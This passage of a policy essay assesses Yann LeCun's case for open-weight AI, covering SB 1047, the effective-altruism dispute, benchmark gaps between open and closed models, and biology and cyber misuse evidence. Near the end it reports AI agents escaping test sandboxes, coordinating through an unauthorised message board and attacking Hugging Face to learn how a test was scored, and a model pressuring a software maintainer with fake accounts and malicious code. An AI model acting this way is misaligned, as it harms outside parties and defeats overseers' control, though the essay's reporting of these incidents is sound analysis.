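The change to "reasonable care" eased this problem but did not remove it, because a cautious lawyer would still worry about how a jury might apply the phrase to a model that cannot be recalled. LeCun had therefore identified a real drawback. His point was that start-ups depend on models that richer companies give away, which supporters missed when they replied, as they often did, that no start-up could afford a $100 million training run. But he was wrong about the scale of the harm. The bill did not affect any open model of the time, and start-ups could have gone on using those models and any later ones that cost less than $100 million to train. Understanding AI expected a market with a closed tier of stronger models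 and an open tier of much weaker ones, which would have hurt many start-ups but come nowhere near killing all of them.

### Hinton, Bengio and the companies' own staff

On 7 August Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) urged lawmakers to pass the bill, calling it "an important and reasonable first step". The other signatories were Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, and Lawrence Lessig, who had spent much of his career defending openness and founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing creative work freely. The four wrote that AI might help people attack infrastructure or build weapons, and that such risks could emerge within years. A week later, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), a reply to Li, described the bill as a "light touch".

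More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September asking him to sign the bill. Hinton endorsed their letter. The next day LeCun replied that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat, he blamed their "inexperience, naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be", and said they wildly overestimated their employers' lead and how fast they could make progress.

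People inside an AI lab may well overrate its progress, since they hear its plans every day and often own its shares. But they also see models before the public does, and some of these signatories were contradicting employers who opposed the bill. Inexperience does not explain Hinton's position. The two sides disagreed about how fast AI would advance, and neither could settle that in 2024 by describing the other's psychology.

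### The large companies mostly opposed it

LeCun had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking rules that would shut out open-source rivals. SB 1047 could have discouraged one such rival, Meta, from publishing its largest models, but Google and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI said the federal government should handle serious AI risks. Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law. TechNet, a trade group whose members included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, lobbied against the bill.

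Anthropic first offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, mainly by letting developers write their own safety plans and holding them liable when a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It did not want the state to enforce detailed rules before any harm occurred. Wiener adopted part of this. The final text tied the largest penalties to actual harm or imminent danger, but still let the attorney general sue over other violations. Anthropic then said that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with all of these firms, also supported it.

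This is poor evidence for the capture charge, since two of the three companies LeCun had named opposed a law that might have hindered their main open competitor. Anthropic fits the charge better, because it favoured rules that its closed models could meet more easily than open models could. But the main change it requested would have eased the bill's requirements for Meta too. The companies' calls for federal action also deserve some suspicion because, as Lovely observed, Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation. Large companies may like the idea of regulation more than any particular bill, and here their interests led most of them to side with LeCun.

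### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

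The second reason resembles LeCun's principle of regulating applications. The first conflicts with his position, since it implies that a good law might have to cover more models, including small open ones. Newsom also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He mentioned neither LeCun nor open models. Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, had also opposed the bill. There is no good evidence that LeCun changed the governor's mind.

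After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, with Li as one of its leaders. Wiener returned with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. A press release on the California Senate website presented it as turning into law voluntary commitments already made by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers liable for critical harm, so a company can publish a large model's weights without being liable under it for what others do with them.

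### From capture to cult

If the companies had not captured SB 1047, effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, may have. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to the movement by writing "EA just doing EA things", according to Fortune (2024).

The comparison with a cult predates the bill. In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen described some of the people who feared AI as "Baptists", zealots influenced by movements he regarded as cult-like, such as effective altruism (Fortune, 2023). LeCun seems to have used similar language about the bill's backers in mid-2024, but Creati.ai (2024) garbled the story by naming the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt as both the bill's author and his target. Wiener wrote the bill, and LeCun probably meant Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety,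 a research and advocacy group whose political arm co-sponsored it.

His remarks in 2026 are better documented. In October he called effective altruism "super toxic" and a "complete disaster", and said its adherents in AI laboratories suffered from "paranoia". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he cited a family tie as evidence. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the movement's best-known funder of AI work. Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views.

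On 22 November LeCun went further, accusing Amodei of exaggerating the dangers since GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, "so that open models would be made illegal". He was replying to a video of Amodei telling the US Senate in 2023 that nobody can monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are released. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that effective altruism "basically owns Anthropic" and is "a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself". Amodei had written in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The company wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

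### Funding, belief and predictions

The insult has a serious argument behind it. When several organisations with the same funder give lawmakers the same warning, the lawmakers may take one opinion for several. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, and the Columbia Journalism Review reported that Wiener wrote the bill with the center's input. Hendrycks put the chance that powerful AI would threaten humanity's existence at 80 per cent. But as Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, noted, it had two other co-sponsors, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action.

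Critics have also discussed how people come to believe such warnings. The Berkeley computer scientist Michael I. Jordan told Libération that young people at the AI companies live in a world where talk of superintelligence is common, and that many have never built real products (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He was discussing Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, claimed that Coxon had belonged to an organised movement before he joined a laboratory, and that the movement had helped him publicise his exit. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argued that the community's history, including "salvation stories" and abusive experiments on its members, matters when its alumni ask the public to trust them.

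If this account is right, insiders' agreement about the danger is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already feared AI chose to work there and then reinforced one another's fears. But Coxon is an awkward example for Jordan, because he had spent three years training large models and even Goertzel called him "the real thing" technically.

The last part of the comparison is that someone who expects an apocalypse can always postpone it, so nothing that happens counts against the belief. LeCun's example of GPT-2 is reasonable. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was a research executive, held back the full model for fear that people would use it to flood the internet with fake news. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the quarrel, describes a test in which Cornell researchers scored the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, and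 a version half its size, which OpenAI had already released, scored 6.72. Holding back the larger one therefore achieved little. However, the scores do not show that either version was harmless, and a false alarm about fake news in 2019 is weak evidence about the risk of biological weapons from later models.

Predictions about new dangers are also hard to test, whether or not the people making them resemble a cult. In the comments on *Sad times for AI safety*, Aaronson's blog post about the veto, one participant imagined someone in 1939 who could consider only the proven harms of nuclear energy. That person would have found a few cases of radiation poisoning and dismissed any control of uranium as hysteria. Physicists in 1939 did have a theory of chain reactions they could use for calculations, and nobody has a comparable theory of how AI might escape control. But SB 1047 did not depend on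 such a theory. Its sponsors told Lovely that they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction, and a developer can test whether a model helps someone plan a cyberattack.

Even in this form, the comparison is a reason to check the movement's claims carefully, but it does not show that any of them is false. Lawmakers had equal reason to check the claims of Meta's chief scientist, or of an investment firm with stakes in AI companies. The comparison also fits Hinton and Bengio poorly. They shared the Turing Award with LeCun and had been leading researchers for decades before they began to warn about AI, and Hinton had left Google so that he could speak more freely. A legislator who ignored every organisation that Open Philanthropy funded would still have to answer their arguments.

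LeCun's two accusations against Amodei are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 he called Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings, but in November he described the warnings as a scheme to outlaw competitors. Andreessen had avoided this problem in his essay by assigning the two motives to different people, sincere "Baptists" who campaign for prohibition and "bootleggers" who quietly profit from it. A person can be both sincere and self-interested, as LeCun himself may have been at Meta, but in that case neither accusation settles whether the warnings are true.

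## Open models, Meta and LeCun's claims since 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models*, a digest of findings by the research group Epoch AI. The release gave LeCun better evidence for his case than any argument about motives. He wrote that open source was catching up with closed source, not China with the United States, according to 凤凰网.

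American policy was also moving toward LeCun's position. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), by two staff members of Andreessen Horowitz, recounts that a study of open-weight models ordered by President Biden recommended monitoring them rather than restricting them. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 went further, promising to encourage them.

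In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". A year later, writing about superintelligence, he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which turned a general commitment into a case-by-case decision. Meta still defended open weights in public in 2026, but it no longer led in making them. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka compared models in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" and found that the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo. LeCun's case had always depended on rich companies continuing to publish their models, and Meta, which he had cited as proof, was now less certain to do so.

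### An attack run on a closed model

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with little human direction. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to spread fear and win rules that would shut out open-source competitors. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made much the same accusation.

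LeCun had a point. The attackers used a closed model, so their success was no reason to restrict open ones in particular. But Anthropic could monitor and close the attackers' accounts, which nobody could have done with an open model.

He left Meta at the end of the year. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports his view that the company had become too concerned with short-term gains and with matching ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. His new company, AMI Labs, raised about €1 billion to build "world models", which learn from images, sound and sensors as well as text, and predict the results of a machine's actions. The move changed his interests, because Meta gave language models away and the value of the company he now runs depends partly on language models being a dead end.

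### Printing presses and sovereignty

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5. LeCun told the VivaTech trade fair in Paris that this was like banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said.

He was defending access to the products of a company he had attacked for years, so nobody could accuse him of partisanship this time. The ban also gave him his best example of why countries should not depend on closed models. A decision in Washington cut off users abroad, which no government could have done if they had already downloaded the weights.

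A few days later, in a speech at the United Nations, he proposed a way to end the dependence on a few generous companies (transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, Belshaw, 2026). In Project Tapestry, each participating country or institution would train a shared model on its own texts, using its own computers. It would keep the texts to itself and send the others only the resulting parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The partners would combine these into one open model, which anyone could fine-tune. LeCun said he had tried to interest Meta's leaders in the idea, but "that didn't quite fly". Delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica supported him, according to *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

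Tapestry would remove a weakness in his argument if it worked. It held its first workshop in May 2026, with participants from countries including India, Japan, Kazakhstan and several in Europe. It has not yet shown that such a federation can match a company that trains on one huge cluster. LeCun described the language models individual countries had built as good but "not great".

In the same speech he said people had "very widely overstated" the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes, and that limiting access to AI for security reasons was "akin to medieval obscurantism". The comparison suits a model that passes on what is in books, but it suits one that can break into a computer network much less well, because a person still has to carry out what a book describes.

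### The industry letter of July 2026

In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Within days there were reports that parts of the Trump administration wanted to restrict advanced Chinese open models. The State of AI, a newsletter, pointed out that this would be hard to enforce because companies already had the weights on their machines. A ban would hurt American start-ups that could not afford the leading closed models, and people outside American jurisdiction would keep their copies.

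On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Mozilla, published an open letter against restrictions (NVIDIA, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, first version). By 2 August it had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The letter makes several of LeCun's arguments, about competition, customers' control of their own data, and outsiders finding flaws, but it concedes more than he usually does. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the later version, accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer should withhold a model.

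Many of the signatories stood to gain, though Mozilla and the Linux Foundation are non-profits. The State of AI observed that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if a handful serve everyone. Google and OpenAI signed a few days late, which left Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In 2023 LeCun had accused the heads of all three of lobbying against open models. Google and OpenAI had now signed in support of them, although *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) suggests that they did so because news coverage had focused on their absence.

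### Did Anthropic want a ban?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued his denial on 27 July. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said a ban would do nothing about his main fear, that an authoritarian government would build a model stronger than any American one and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government need not publish the weights. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (Constantin, 2026) lists the three other measures he proposed: keeping advanced chips from authoritarian states, stopping industrial-scale "distillation", and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of copying Claude this way.

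Masnick thought these measures would take away most of what makes open models useful. Sacks objected to the tests. He called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues (Fortune, 2026).

Whether an open model could pass a test would depend on what the test measured. If monitoring of users counted, an open model might fail where an equally capable closed one passed, because its publisher could not monitor users. The same problem arises with the EU's duty to reduce systemic risk. Amodei's denial is accurate, since he does not want to outlaw open weights as such, but his policy could still stop the release of the most capable ones. LeCun is right to see the policy as a threat to open models, but he has not shown that this is its purpose.

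LeCun nevertheless made that charge on 22 November, when he called Amodei's warnings "a new form of medieval obscurantism". Faisal reports that LeCun compared them to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic and said Amodei had left OpenAI "because he wasn't going to have control". The post was a reply to Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate about losing control of released weights. By then, Meta and more than 200 other signatories of the July letter had accepted that loss of control as a fact.

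### Measuring the gap in months

LeCun's prediction that open models would keep up has held up well. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the best open model about three months behind the best public closed ones, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that combines many benchmarks into one index. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, makes a similar calculation. For each open model, it finds the earliest closed model with the same score and counts the time between the two releases. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 and came out 3.4 months later. By this measure, the gap was almost ten months in December 2024.

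*How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not. All these figures leave out the stronger models that companies keep for their own use.

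In cybersecurity, open models trail closed ones by more than Raschka's figure. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open model on its index of cyber tests, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar lag in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated company networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. One network required 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and just under seven months earlier on that network. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

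A short lag between closed and open models helps LeCun's argument about concentrated power but weakens his argument about safety. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. LeCun said in 2024 that the widest possible release would keep the "bad guys" behind, but in cybersecurity much of the defenders' head start comes from companies that do not release their weights.

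### Chinese models and American leadership

LeCun had told the Senate in 2023 that American industry would build on open models faster than its adversaries could. By 2026 many of the open models it was building on were Chinese. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80 per cent of developers working with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face. They worry that whoever supplies the models on which other people build their AI will also shape its values.

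*Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) cites the same facts as a reason for more American open models. Lambert and Xu argue that American start-ups save money with Chinese models and can train the censorship out of them, and that restrictions would push the rest of the world towards China.

Jeffrey Ding told the same Senate committee that spreading a technology through an economy matters more than inventing it. If he is right, American companies gain from good free models whoever makes them. But openness has not kept the United States in the lead in open models, and DeepSeek's success was a victory for China as well as for openness, though LeCun read it as a victory only for openness. His argument about cultural diversity has held up better. A ministry in Senegal now has several strong models to adapt, which it did not have in 2023, but most of them come from companies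 in China, which he also regarded as a threat to diversity.

### New mathematics

In January 2024 LeCun told TIME that then-current AI systems could not invent new things. That was nearly true of language models working alone. Google DeepMind's FunSearch had found new results in combinatorics a month earlier, but it used an automatic checker to filter thousands of programs written by a language model.

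That is no longer true. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than *n* itself: for any ε > 0, it stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning". Two months later Anthropic described, in "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude", how its model Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had examined the scheme for two years without finding the attack, which took the model 60 hours and about $100,000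 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

LeCun has partly adjusted his position. He told the UN that language models are "only smart in two areas", coding and mathematics. He said they can invent new things there "a little bit", because a computer can automatically check whether a program or proof is right. The explanation is good, and HAWK fits it, but "a little bit" understates settling an 80-year-old conjecture. The limit to those two areas doesn't look firm either. In November 2026 OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed with some help from specialised biology models. Of the 322 designs, 35 bound their targets, which a computer could not have determined automatically.

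His other claim, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, is about the future, and none of these results refutes it. He points out that systems which pass the bar exam still cannot do housework. Models are improving at some of the skills housework requires. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the top score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, though assembling furniture is harder than spotting mistakes in a photograph. LeCun may yet be right, but that would not make present models safe to publish, because Mythos Preview broke HAWK without human-level intelligence.

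### What attackers gain

The evidence on biological weapons is still mixed. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked virologists and language models 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. The virologists got 22 per cent right in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 got 44 per cent. This undermines LeCun's claim that models offer little beyond a web search, at least as a source of advice.

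Turning advice into laboratory results is harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of work with viruses. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had language models. About 5 per cent of those with models completed the core sequence, against nearly 7 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Across the separate tasks, the best estimate was that a model made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is the best support for LeCun's 2024 argument that laboratory skill was the real obstacle. However, it tested models from mid-2025, and the open models of late 2026 are stronger.

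Evidence from cybersecurity now weighs against LeCun's position. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the corrected code becomes public before the update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could use such fixes to work out the flaw and write a program exploiting it. It produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that required only one click from the victim. AISI tested models on networks without active defenders, so its results may overstate what a model could do against a well-protected company. But price is not much of an obstacle. A full-length attack run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19, against about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

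Safeguards did little to slow these tests. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply. In an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A more durable method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities, and further training on 300 million tokens of such texts did not give them the missing knowledge. They could still use the information if it was supplied in a prompt. The method suits biology better than cybersecurity, because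 dangerous biology texts are fairly distinct, while finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that limits on closed models are now largely pointless, because comparable open ones soon follow. This is close to LeCun's view that secrecy cannot last, but it does not support his view that the danger is small. Uren was writing about a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks.

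### What defenders gain

Open weights also help defenders. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines to look for weaknesses in its code without sending that code to an outside company, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model halfway through the work. AISI says that some safety research requires access to the weights, including some of the work by its own team studying models' inner workings. *Deep Ignorance* was research of this kind. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment was too, in a way, and it gives software makers a reason to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

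These benefits are real, but nobody has measured them against the help that open models give attackers. Researchers can often make do with a model somewhat behind the best, so their needs are a stronger argument for publishing most models than for publishing the most capable ones.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. These were supposed to be working in sandboxes, closed environments without contact with each other or the outside world. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

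LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed OpenAI's management. One of the company's safety researchers said poor understanding of cybersecurity was a main reason AI might do great harm.

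He is right that a better sandbox would have stopped the attack. But the sandbox's flaws, which let the agents out, don't explain why hundreds of them joined in attacking a company nobody had asked them to attack. They didn't need an urge to dominate. Their goal was a high score, as it was for the boat in Ding's example, and breaking into Hugging Face looked like a way to learn how to get one.

Another test that July suggests that bad engineering is only part of the explanation. AISI ran an exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, which gives some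 support to LeCun's belief that engineers will fix such faults one at a time.

Both incidents involved closed models, so keeping the weights private did not prevent them, though it did mean that someone could switch the agents off. If LeCun is right that the sandboxes were at fault, then safety depends on the competence of whoever runs the model, and anyone can run a model with open weights.
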